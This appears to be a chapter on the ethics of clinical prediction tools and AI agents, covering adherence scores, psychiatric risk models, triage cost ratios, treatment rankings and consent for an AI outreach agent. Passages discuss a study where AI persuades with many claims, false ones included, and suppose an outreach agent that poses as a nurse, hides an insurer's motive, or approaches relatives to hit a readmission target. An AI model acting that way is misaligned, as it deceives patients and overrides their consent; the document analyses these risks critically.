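*Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity* (Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens, 2025) found no national change in how often US women tried labour or gave birth vaginally after a caesarean once the fairer version of the calculator came out, either overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. Among women who tried labour, 77.2% of White, 75.0% of Hispanic, 71.0% of Asian and 67.0% of Black women gave birth vaginally. Perhaps the calculator had influenced fewer decisions than its critics feared. But hospitals may have adopted the new version and kept the old cut-off, and about half of rural hospitals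 do not offer vaginal birth after a caesarean at all. National rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Defenders of the old calculator can point to the remaining gap. If Black women succeed less often, a score that ignores race may overstate their chances, and informed consent requires accurate information. Yet the gap may come from differences in care, and a lower score would make it look like a fact about the patient's body. She may also care about a different outcome from the one the calculator predicts. *Severe Maternal Morbidity by Race and Ethnicity and Birth Mode* found that severe complications were more common among Black and Latinx patients after a planned repeat caesarean than after a vaginal birth. That comparison makes labour look somewhat safer than it is, because a woman can only choose to attempt a vaginal birth, and failed attempts end in unplanned caesareans,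 which had the highest complication rates.

### Refill rates and reasoned refusals

Unlike the birth calculator, which bears on one decision, an adherence score can affect a patient for years. In the United States, Medicare gives private insurers star ratings and pays bonuses to those that do well. The ratings have long included the share of members who keep collecting prescribed drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol. A member counts as adherent if the collected supply covers at least 80% of the days from the first collection to the end of the year.

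Suppose a man starts a statin, a cholesterol drug, on 1 January and collects two 30-day supplies. His muscles ache, and after discussing his risk of a heart attack with his doctor, he decides to stop. His supply covers 60 of the year's 365 days, or 16%, so he counts as a failure. A woman who collects every packet and throws it away scores 100%. Pharmacy records show what people collected but not why they stopped, so an informed refusal looks the same as forgetting or being unable to pay.

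The 80% line also affects whom an insurer has reason to call. By October the man can no longer reach it, and a call to him cannot improve the rating. A member at 78% can still be brought over the line, even if her medical need is much smaller. An insurer could instead record "stopped after discussion" as a separate outcome, leave those members out of the ratio and end the calls. It would then have a reason to record discussions that never took place, so someone independent would need to check a sample with the patients themselves. (Tuberculosis is a harder case, because a patient who stops treatment can endanger other people.)

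### Sensor pills and missed-prescription alerts

Proteus Digital Health, a US company, developed a sensor that goes inside a tablet to check whether patients swallow the medication they collect. Stomach acid activates the sensor, a patch on the skin picks up the signal, and an app records the drug, the dose and the time. *Digital medication and patients' right of autonomy in Spain* (Pérez Álvarez, 2024) reports that US regulators authorized the sensor's use with other drugs in 2012. In November 2017 they approved Abilify MyCite, which combines the sensor with the antipsychotic aripiprazole, for adults with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or depression.

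The evidence showed that the system could detect tablets but not that patients took more of them, and the US label said that no improvement in adherence had been established. The product cost far more than generic aripiprazole. Proteus filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and Otsuka, the drug's maker, bought its technology.

Pérez Álvarez's objection would apply even if the pill had worked. Under Spanish law, he argues, a capable patient has no duty to take a medicine as prescribed or to tell the doctor whether she has. The doctor may ask, but a carer may report on her only if she agrees. A sensor removes her choice not to tell the doctor, unless she can take off the patch without losing anything.

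Alerts about missed prescriptions need no special pill and reach many more people. *Automated Decision Support For Community Mental Health Services* (van Kasteren, Strobel and colleagues, 2022) followed a pilot at a community clinic in South Australia in 2019 and 2020. The software used Australia's national health record to raise an alert when a patient had not refilled a prescription or had missed a six-monthly review with a family doctor. It also covered former patients, because the designers hoped to catch relapses among people whom no clinician was seeing.

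At first every clinician except the site psychiatrist refused to sign up. Their main worry was that seeing an alert might give them a legal duty to act on it, which they would not have if they never looked. Social workers feared for their relationships with voluntary patients, which depend on trust, and one clinician doubted that people had expected anyone to use their records this way. A clinician who fears blame for ignoring an alert will make the call whatever the patient has said before, so patients can come under pressure even if nobody intends it.

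Staff contacted or tried to contact 242 patients. Only a few of the alerts they followed up involved someone who had stopped medication without supervision. In other cases the pharmacy had been slow to report, the case manager already knew, or the patient was getting medicine in hospital or in custody. One clinician reported that patients felt reassured by the extra support, and staff resistance faded as the calls went well. The account of patients' reactions is encouraging but second-hand, because the researchers interviewed staff and not patients.

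Some patients want monitoring. An older man may forget whether he has taken his morning tablets. A woman with bipolar disorder may know from experience that she stops her medication just before she becomes ill, and may want her sister to know within days if she stops. Refusing these patients a sensor or an alert to protect their autonomy would override their own choice. Pérez Álvarez points out that very old people and those with serious mental illness could benefit most from such technology, but are also among those who refuse it. The patient should decide which drug the system tracks, who receives the alert and what that person may do about it. She should also be able to switch the system off without losing her prescription or her doctor.

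### When an outreach agent persuades

An insurer or clinic can now have a language model conduct the follow-up conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the one closest to patient outreach, participants exchanged messages with an AI model or a professional fundraiser, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

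The other experiments, on political opinions, suggest why. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, it made about 12, and its advantage over the best debaters disappeared. The number of claims predicted how far people changed their minds, and false claims were associated with as much persuasion as true ones. How strongly participants suspected a partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false.

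Whether this counts as manipulation depends on how the claims change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Each claim may add a reason, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one reason that matters to a particular person. Either would be persuasion rather than manipulation. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them, and an operator that relied on this would bypass their judgment. The experiments do not show which explanation is right, so an operator cannot defend messages full of claims merely by showing that each claim is true. It could ask patients afterwards to give the main reasons for and against the treatment, and shorten the messages if they cannot.

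Other cases are clearer, such as one-sided facts and appeals to guilt, which are as manipulative in a text message as in a discharge conversation. An agent also misleads a patient if it poses as a nurse, or says it is calling out of concern for her heart when the call is for the sake of the insurer's rating. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. That was reasonable because participants had agreed to join an experiment, but an outreach service cannot use that justification.

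The results may not carry over fully to medicine. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake, and a patient's own doctor may be harder to outdo. The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. But a change of mind that lasts an afternoon is enough to affect a decision made once, such as accepting a nursing-home bed or a date for surgery. When the decision recurs, as with a daily tablet, an operator whose influence wears off has a reason to keep calling. A limit on contact after a clear refusal therefore matters more as the agent becomes more persuasive.

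### Predicting involuntary admission

Psychiatric services in many countries can admit severely ill people against their will. In *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*, Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024) tried to predict such admissions from the health records of adults treated in the Central Denmark Region between 2013 and 2021, covering 50,364 voluntary hospital stays by 17,968 patients. At the end of each stay, the model estimated the chance of an involuntary admission within 180 days. It used 1,828 pieces of information, including diagnoses, drugs, earlier coercion and words in clinical notes. The researchers excluded anyone with an involuntary admission in the previous two years, since staff would already know about the risk.

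The researchers trained the model on 85% of the data and tested it on other patients. In the test, it ranked a discharge followed by an involuntary admission above one that was not 84% of the time. The figure during training was 79%, so performance elsewhere could well be lower. If staff had flagged the 5% of discharges with the highest scores, they would have flagged 301, of which 109 were followed by an involuntary admission and 192 were not. They would have missed another 168 discharges that were followed by one.

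The purpose was to prevent coercion. A flag would prompt staff to offer closer outpatient care or a crisis plan, in which a patient writes down, while well, what should happen if she becomes ill. The median time between the first correct flag and the admission was 70 days, long enough to write a crisis plan. As with readmission scores, the harm of a false alarm depends on how staff use it. The 192 false alarms here do little harm if they lead to an offer that people can turn down, but more if they lead staff to detain someone sooner or a family to call the police.

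However, the Danish model predicts decisions to use force, which are an imperfect proxy for being too ill to decide. Two people may be equally ill, but if only one has a relative who can stay with her until a doctor comes, the other may be taken away by police. The model's strongest predictors included earlier detention during a hospital stay and the word "police" in the notes. Perfalk and colleagues plausibly interpret "police" as a sign of severe illness, but it may also identify people whose crises tend to end in force. *Predicting involuntary hospitalization in psychiatry*, a Swiss study of 25,584 admissions, found that three facts, including who had referred the patient, predicted compulsion moderately well. In *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* (2025), a Dutch study, the best predictor was an earlier episode of compulsory care.

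Once such a model is in use, its flags can affect the records later used to judge it. If a flag makes staff quicker to detain a patient, the records will seem to confirm it, but if a crisis plan works, the same flag will look like a false alarm. Language models that recommend mental health referrals more readily for some groups of patients could affect the records in the same way. The risk model's later accuracy therefore cannot show whether it is helping. A service could find out by showing the flags to randomly chosen teams and comparing how often their patients and other teams' patients are detained.

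Refusing the crisis plan could also count against a patient. The Danish model uses clinical notes, and a note that she "declined support" might raise her next score. A service can test for this by adding such a note to existing records and running the model again. It should also keep the score out of detention decisions, which ought to rest on an examination of the patient that day.

How many people a service should flag depends on what it does after flagging them. If staff flagged 20% of discharges instead of 5%, they would catch 73% of those that led to an involuntary admission, up from 39%, but five in six flags would be false alarms. A service might accept that many false alarms if a flag leads to an invitation to write a crisis plan, but not if it leads to an unannounced home visit.

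## Deciding whose values set the trade-off between outcomes

If a service using the Danish psychiatric model flagged 20% of discharges instead of 5%, it would catch about 93 more that led to an involuntary admission and add about 810 false alarms. A service that makes this change is treating a missed case as at least roughly nine times as bad as a false alarm, even if its staff have never discussed that ratio.

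### From a probability to a recommendation

Every recommendation under uncertainty combines a probability with a judgment of how bad each possible error would be. Two doctors can agree that a man has a 15% chance of needing emergency care and still disagree about sending him to hospital, without either misreading the evidence.

When there are only two possible errors, one number can express the judgment. This is the cost ratio r, which is how many times worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed case costs r units. If the man needs emergency care with probability p, keeping him at home has an expected cost of p × r, and sending him in has an expected cost of 1 − p. Sending him in is better when pr > 1 − p, which rearranges to:

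p > 1/(1 + r)

| Cost ratio r | Refer when p exceeds | Most false alarms worth accepting to catch one more case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 5 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 100 |

The same formula gives the ratio r from a threshold t, since r = (1 − t)/t. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical predictions, gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He therefore regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

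A software threshold implies a ratio in the same way. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a system that recommends follow-up when the chance of cancer is above 80%. That threshold gives r = 0.25, which makes an unnecessary follow-up four times as bad as a missed cancer. The figure is only an illustration, but a programmer could easily choose 80% because it seems certain enough. The doctor may then see the recommendation without the probability or the threshold behind it.

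The formula assumes that the probability is accurate and that correct decisions have no downsides. A necessary trip to hospital is still unpleasant and expensive, so r should compare the extra harm of missing an emergency with the extra harm of an unnecessary trip. Even a high r justifies only a recommendation, which the patient can decline.

### A consumer triage tool with no stated ratio

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI released to consumers in early 2026, advises people on how urgently they need care. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 short written patient cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as race and sex. Three physicians independently judged how urgent each case was. According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, the tool underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies and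 overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

The tool may have failed to recognize these emergencies, or it may have recognized the danger but required too high a probability before sending anyone to hospital. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by giving the same cases to six language models, each at three levels of reasoning.

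The researchers asked each model, in separate conversations, how likely the patient was to need emergency care and whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. The first question did not mention costs or what would follow. One case was a 58-year-old former smoker who had passed red urine once, without pain, and felt fine. Using a standard statistical model of choice, the researchers found the probability threshold for answering yes that best reproduced each model's answers, and converted it to a cost ratio. A threshold of 17% gives a ratio of about 5. A single threshold generally accounted for 80 to 100% of a model's decisions.

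The researchers then repeated the second question with each of seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. The prompt gave the costs as numbers, such as 10 for a missed emergency and 1 for an unnecessary visit, and told the model to minimize the expected cost.

The main analysis used 576 case versions, including 64 clear emergencies. It excluded another 384 in which physicians agreed that the patient needed urgent attention but were unsure whether that meant the emergency department. On the 576 included versions, ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. GPT-5-mini, the small model reportedly behind the tool, was much better at ranking patients than that result suggests. Like three larger models, it gave a true emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency at least 95% of the time. Without any stated ratio, the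 three larger models caught 94 to 100% of emergencies and had false-alarm rates of 12 to 28%.

When the prompt set the harm of a missed emergency at five or ten times that of an unnecessary visit, GPT-5-mini caught roughly 50% more emergencies without sending in more patients without emergencies. Lowering the threshold for sending patients in usually adds false alarms, so the lack of extra ones suggests that the instruction also made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probability estimates.

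Whether the larger models' behaviour is better depends on r and on how common emergencies are. ChatGPT Health missed about 33 of the 64 emergencies and sent in about 51 patients unnecessarily. A model with the worst figures in the larger models' ranges, catching 94% of emergencies and sending in 28% of other patients, would miss about 4 emergencies and send in about 143 patients unnecessarily. It would be the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary visit. One in nine of these cases was an emergency. If only one in a hundred real users had an emergency, the break-even ratio would rise from about 3 to about 39. A ratio that seems cautious on test cases may therefore be hard to defend in a service used mostly by people with minor complaints.

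Models differed in how closely they followed the stated ratio. GPT and DeepSeek models followed it closely across most of the range when they reasoned before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, the decisions of GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely changed with the ratio. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their decisions in the right direction but by less than the ratio required, especially at extreme ratios. An operator who writes "missing an emergency is ten times worse" into a system's instructions therefore has to check that the system's decisions change to match.

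The finding that unstated preferences explain much of the problem also needs a qualification, because inaccurate probabilities may contribute too. Judged against their own probabilities, the models by default gave missed emergencies moderately or much more weight than false alarms. But when the researchers added more cases and counted the uncertain ones as emergencies, GPT-5-mini caught only 42% of them. Both results can hold if its probabilities are too low. A model that gives a real emergency a 5% chance will keep the patient at home even if it weighs a missed emergency 10 times as heavily as a false alarm. Most of the models produced poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning the stated chances did not match how often patients needed emergency care.

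Yamin and colleagues propose that clinicians at a hospital review a modest sample of local cases and state the ratio they want. The hospital would then set the threshold that gives the lowest total of errors on those cases, weighted by that ratio, regardless of what probability the model assigns to that threshold. This works as long as the model still ranks patients well and the hospital repeats the exercise as its patients change.

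The researchers could not reproduce ChatGPT Health because the version that Ramaswamy's team tested is no longer available, and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions, safeguards or exact configuration. Of the models in the study, GPT-5-mini with reasoning agreed most often with the tool's published decisions. But the tool caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate, so a badly chosen threshold cannot fully explain the emergencies it missed.

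The test's format may also have contributed to the triage failures. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, point out that Ramaswamy's team made the tool choose among four lettered options and answer without asking questions. They gave five other models an asthma emergency, testing each 25 times with lettered options and 25 times without. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs with the options and in all 25 when it answered in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the runs with the options and all 25 without them, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

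Their study is limited because language models wrote its 17 scenarios and judged the free-text answers, and the researchers had no access to ChatGPT Health. When they used the original prompts and removed the restrictions step by step, some models improved and others got worse. Still, the criticism applies to the cost ratios that Yamin and colleagues recovered, because Yamin's team also required a one-word answer. The same models may apply different ratios in conversation than they did in the test.

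This does not determine what the ratio should be. A parent worried about a feverish child at midnight may want a much higher ratio than an insurer that pays for emergency visits. Crowding in an emergency department is also a reason to prefer a lower ratio, but because it concerns other patients, it should be weighed openly as part of deciding who gets limited care.

### Longer survival or better months

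A single ratio is not enough when treatments differ in several ways at once. Suppose a woman with advanced cancer can choose between two treatments. Treatment A offers 24 months at a quality of life of 0.5, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Treatment B offers 18 months at 0.8. A system that maximizes survival recommends A, while one that maximizes quality-adjusted time recommends B, because months multiplied by quality come to 12 for A and 14.4 for B.

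Suppose that her daughter is getting married in month 22. She may reasonably choose A again. The multiplication treats months of the same quality as interchangeable, but they are not interchangeable to her. A is better for her if being at the wedding is worth more to her than 2.4 extra months of full health.

She also needs to know her chance of being alive for the wedding in month 22, which neither calculation includes. Survival figures are usually medians, so half of patients die sooner. If the risk of death stays constant from month to month, her chance is about 53% with A and 43% with B. She might decide that a ten-point better chance of seeing the wedding is not worth the worse months that come with A. A system that only ranks the treatments would not show her these odds.

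The quality scores are also value judgments. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to obtain them. In a time trade-off, a person says how much time in good health would be worth as much as a longer time in poorer health. Someone who values 12 months in good health as much as 24 months with A's side effects gives those 24 months a quality score of 0.5. In a standard gamble, the person chooses between living in the poorer state for certain and a gamble with probability p of good health for the same length of time and probability 1 − p of death. The score is the value of p at which the person has no preference.

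Both methods are slow, and the wording of the questions affects the answers. Analysts therefore often use averages from population surveys, which may not fit the individual patient. If this woman rated life on A at 0.65 instead of 0.5, A would score 15.6 and overtake B even without the wedding.

Patients facing the same decision differ in what they prefer. In *Palliative chemotherapy or best supportive care?*, researchers interviewed 140 people with cancer who were choosing between chemotherapy that could not cure them and care aimed only at comfort. At the start, 68% favoured chemotherapy. That share may be too high for patients in general, because another 39 people were too unwell to take part. Doctors' priorities are not a reliable substitute for patients' own. In *Patients’ preferences*, a study of lung cancer treatment, Mühlbacher and Bethge (2014) note that experts do not necessarily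 weight the goals of treatment as patients do.

### Should the software know what the patient values?

Watson for Oncology, the IBM system that ranked treatments by length of life, would have put A first for everyone, matching the preference of the woman with the wedding only by coincidence. It sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Rosalind McDougall, who wanted such rankings to follow each patient's values, objected that the system did nothing to show doctors and patients that values were involved, so people might think the computer had worked out the right answer. She also objected to asking patients what they value only after showing them a ranked list, because by then they are reacting to someone else's priorities.

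Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replied that Watson gives advice and leaves the decision to the doctor and patient. He argued that doctors have always had to avoid framing options in ways that steer patients, so the problem did not begin with software. He also thought that machine learning could take account of patients' varied values better than an overworked oncologist could. But he warned that including the patient's view in the calculation might make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical.

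Di Nucci is right that human advice is not neutral. Even the evidence doctors rely on reflects earlier choices about what matters. If a cancer trial measured survival and tumour size but not exhaustion, an oncologist can say little with confidence about exhaustion, however much the patient cares about it. This is a good reason not to compare software with an imaginary doctor who has no priorities, but it does not justify building one priority into the software. A patient who dislikes a doctor's priorities can look for another doctor, whereas a widely used system applies the same priorities in every hospital that buys it.

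The worry about "purely medical" advice also applies to Watson's ranking, since putting survival first is a judgment about what matters. The medical part is the estimate of what each treatment does. Di Nucci's point about opacity is stronger. If treatment B drops from first to second place, the doctor needs to know whether new evidence or the patient's answers caused the change. A system can show this by displaying the estimated outcomes separately from the weights it gives them.

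Studies of Watson mostly measured how often it agreed with doctors. The systematic review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* found 26 studies of the system, with agreement ranging from 23.2% to 95.83%. Agreement tended to be lower for older patients and those with advanced disease, and in places where the recommended treatments were hard to get. High agreement would not show that the advice suited patients, because the doctors' and the software's recommendations may both put survival first.

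Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest a better measure, value-congruence, which is how well a patient's choice matches what she says matters to her. It comes from research on patient decision aids, which are leaflets and programs that help people choose between treatments. A hospital could compare value-congruence between patients whose doctors used the system and patients whose doctors did not. Lower congruence with the system would support McDougall's concern, and higher congruence would support Di Nucci's optimism.

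Language models can easily be adapted to different values, but people other than the patient can also choose those values. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy who might gain little or no height from two years of daily growth-hormone injections. They had it respond in turn as the treating doctor, the insurer and the boy's parents. *Clinical AI needs visible value labels* describes a hypothetical man of 60 with back pain. A system shaped by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends a scan, while an insurer's system recommends waiting and physical therapy. Either recommendation could be medically defensible, and the man would have no way to tell whose interests had shaped it.

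That article summarizes a proposal to label clinical AI with the values it tends to favour, based on tests with cases in which values conflict. Such a label would help a hospital choose between products, but it would not show a doctor what a particular patient wants or guarantee that the system responds when she says so. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) found that four models all responded to patients' stated wishes, but only modestly.

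### A fixed default, a personal setting or no ranking

A fixed default is the simplest option and sometimes the only workable one. Someone with chest pain at midnight should not have to complete a questionnaire about attitudes to risk, and some patients have no settled preference or do not want to give one. Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system with no stated priorities should ask for them or apply a clear, explicit default that favours safety. The operator should publish the ratio in words that patients can argue with, such as "we would rather send ten people to hospital unnecessarily than miss one emergency". Any default will be wrong for some patients, who may not realize that they can ask for something different.

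Setting a threshold for each patient suits decisions that allow time for a conversation, such as whether to investigate a suspicious scan. In a 2022 commentary described by Stanford HAI, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and her co-authors reject a single threshold for everyone. They propose a short survey before the test that asks, for example, whether a patient would rather risk complications from treating a harmless tumour than miss a cancer. If a scan then shows a 12% chance of cancer, doctors should offer and recommend a biopsy to a patient who would want one at 5%, while a patient who would want one only at 20% could reasonably wait.

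This arrangement requires a more accurate model than a fixed default does. If the man's real risk is 25% but the model estimates 12%, it will advise him to wait when, by his own standard, he should have the biopsy. A hospital can correct one fixed threshold by reviewing local cases, but personal thresholds need accurate probabilities across the whole range. The survey can also mislead, because many patients have never heard of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed them, and cannot weigh it until someone explains it. Patient groups at Stanford and Washington University rejected any version that left the doctor out. The commentary accepts either a tailored recommendation that a clinician can overrule or a plain probability that doctor and patient interpret together.

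For a choice like the one between A and B, it is usually better to show the outcomes without a ranking. The screen would give the expected survival, the side effects and the chance of being alive in month 22, and the doctor would discuss them with the patient. Macri and Roberts (2023), in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, set out an order for this conversation. The doctor first checks that the patient understands her illness, then asks what matters most to her, then goes through all the suitable options, and only then helps her choose the one that fits. Asking about values before showing the options answers McDougall's objection to the ranked list.

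Even without a ranking, someone still makes a value judgment in deciding which outcomes appear and in what order. Going without a ranking also takes time that a busy clinic may not have, and a frightened patient may want to hear what her doctor would do. The doctor can recommend an option and explain why, saying, "You told me the wedding matters more than anything, so I would choose A." If the patient then realizes that she would rather feel well this summer, her new answer should replace the one she gave on the questionnaire.

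## Getting consent, telling patients about the AI, and acting on a refusal

A 72-year-old man goes home after a week in hospital with heart failure. The hospital follows up its patients with an outreach agent, a language model that can send messages, book visits, order equipment and contact relatives. The agent is meant to lower the 30-day readmission rate. On his second day at home, it offers him three visits from a nurse to weigh him, check his tablets and look for swelling, but he does not want a nurse in his house.

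The visits might well help him, but the hospital still needs his agreement. It has to work out which of the agent's actions require fresh consent, check who may decide, give that person the information that matters to the decision, ask for consent, record the answer, and stop if the person refuses.

### Which actions need fresh consent

When he was admitted, the man signed a general form agreeing to treatment, follow-up and electronic messages. The form can reasonably cover a text asking how he slept, but not a home visit from a nurse, because nobody had suggested one when he signed. The hospital might still argue that his signature covers everything the agent does. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, call this kind of agreement "front-door consent". Patients sign a long standard form before anyone has proposed a particular treatment, and their only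 alternative is to go without care at that clinic. They write that such consent is both coerced and often unwitting.

An action needs fresh consent if it touches the patient's body, brings someone into his home, starts or changes a treatment, gives his information to someone new, or costs him money. For this agent, that includes the visits, any change to his tablets and any message to his daughter. A reminder about an appointment he has already accepted doesn't need fresh consent. If he had to approve every reminder, he would soon tap "agree" without reading, and might accept the nurse the same way.

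Spector-Bagdady and London contrast a mental health chatbot, which a patient can decline to use, with a sepsis alert built into the hospital's records, which patients and clinicians usually cannot opt out of. They would require good evidence that either tool is safe, effective and fair before a hospital uses it, and would ask for consent only where the patient has a real choice. The readmission score that put the man on the agent's list resembles the sepsis alert. His signature cannot make a bad score acceptable, and the hospital still needs to ask him about the visits even if the score is good.

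### Which actions a clinician must approve

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes five levels of autonomy for clinical AI. A level applies to one task and action in a particular workflow, so the same agent can operate at several levels. The examples below apply the levels to the hospital's outreach.

| Level | Example | Must a person authorize each case? |
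|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Lists the patients who went home this week | There is no action to authorize |
| A1, advisory decision support | Suggests that a nurse offer the man visits | A person takes any action |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares a booking and holds it for approval | Yes, before the booking goes out |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Books visits itself, within set limits | No |
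| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Runs his follow-up for weeks and changes the plan as it goes | No |

The agent needs case-by-case authorization at A2 but not at A3. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls for human oversight before irreversible or high-consequence actions, and warns against a nominal check at the end. By that standard, the agent should not change the man's tablets at any level above A2. At A3, it could cancel a visit he has refused, because he can easily rebook and a nurse might arrive while the agent waits for approval.

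The agent needs the man's consent before any visit, whichever level it works at, even if a clinician has authorized the visit. A nurse can confirm that a visit makes medical sense, but only he can agree to let her in. His consent matters even more at A3, where no clinician looks at the booking first.

Approval can also become a formality. In November 2026 Utah's AI policy office published a draft law that defines meaningful review as a licensed provider's evaluation of the specific output for the specific person before it reaches the patient. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five practices that would not qualify:

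- looking at some outputs and skipping the rest
- reviewing advice that the patient has already received
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is finished, without judging the advice itself
- treating a clinician's silence as approval
- relying on a reviewer who has more cases than she can judge properly, or who lacks the time or facts to do so

A hospital can also make the fourth mistake with patients. If it texts a patient "A nurse will visit on Tuesday. Reply STOP to cancel", it is treating silence as consent, and the patient may not see the message until Wednesday.

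### AI that renews prescriptions in Utah

Utah is already testing AI that acts without a clinician's approval. Since January 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through Doctronic, an AI service. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah officials waived those requirements and that the US Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene.

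Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot. A patient picks one of about 190 medicines, answers a few questions and pays $4. The company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and calls a clinician only when its rules require it. Between January and September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests. Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events.

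Utah's medical board wants the pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen objects that renewing a prescription often requires judgment about side effects, overdue laboratory tests and interactions with new drugs (*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*, 2026). The state has nevertheless expanded the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists further pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on.

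In the Doctronic prescription pilot, the patient starts each renewal herself, so her wish is fairly clear, but no clinician approves it. If her legs ache, she may not know that the drug could be the cause, and she needs to know that to make an informed choice to continue. Checking whether doctors agree with the AI's decisions would not reveal this gap if the doctors saw only the same few answers from the patient. The outreach agent, by contrast, contacts patients who haven't asked for anything, so the hospital has to find out what they want.

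### Who may decide

The man decides about the visits, since the law presumes that he has capacity. The agent first has to confirm that it is speaking to him. If his daughter answers his phone and says "Yes, please send someone", her answer does not count as his consent. If the agent opened by mentioning his heart, it has also disclosed his diagnosis to her.

An agent that has a readmission target and learns from results may approach worried relatives first if they accept visits more readily than patients do. The hospital should let the agent contact only people the patient has named, and tell them only what he has agreed to share. If he seems confused, for example because he thinks he is still on the ward, the agent should hand the conversation to a clinician, who can assess his capacity and, if he lacks it, find out who decides for him.

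### Does the law require doctors to mention AI?

The man needs to know what the nurse would do, how the visits might help, what could happen without them, and what alternatives he has, such as a check at the clinic. Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether he must also hear that the hospital used AI.

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that US doctors generally face no liability for failing to mention AI that helped them form a recommendation. A patient who sues must show that the doctor did not disclose a specific risk, that the risk came about, that she or a prudent person in her place would have declined if told, and that no exception applied. Cohen found US states still about evenly split between the reasonable patient's standard of disclosure and the professional standard, although many courts have moved towards the former. Some states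 require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, so their law might not cover the offer of a nurse's visit.

No court had decided whether doctors must tell patients they used AI, so Cohen worked by analogy. Doctors rely on old lectures, journal articles and memories of recent patients without listing them, and they need not list AI if it is one more input of that kind. Doctors also properly prescribe drugs whose workings they cannot explain, if they have good evidence that the drugs work. Cohen uses this comparison to answer the concern that an opaque system is more like astrology, which any patient would want to know about.

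Other cases favour disclosure. In *Perna v. Pirozzi*, a New Jersey patient said he had asked for a particular urologist, but two colleagues operated while that urologist was off duty. The state's highest court held that all three could be liable. The more automatically a doctor adopts an AI's recommendation, the more the AI's role resembles such a substitution, though these cases concern who operates, not who advises. Cohen thought a duty to disclose was more plausible when the AI is opaque, when it dominates the decision, when surgery is involved, or when the hospital uses it to cut costs or for another goal besides the patient's health. A doctor who falsely denies using AI when a patient asks might also be liable.

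With the outreach agent, it is also unclear who would owe the duty, since no doctor takes part in the conversation. Courts have usually placed this duty on the physician, not the hospital. Cohen mentions a 2012 Utah appeals court ruling that a hospital has its own duty to obtain consent when it authorizes unfamiliar equipment, but the ruling has had little influence.

Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, draws a different conclusion from cases about substitute surgeons, trainees and outsourced readings of scans. In radiology, AI flags suspected abnormalities and influences which scans radiologists look at first, usually without the patient's knowledge. Rodriguez argues that a reasonable patient would consider this significant, and proposes that doctors acknowledge AI whenever it plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Patients could use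 this information, for example by seeking a second opinion before agreeing to surgery, but the rule would not entitle them to a technical explanation, a veto over the AI or a human-only alternative.

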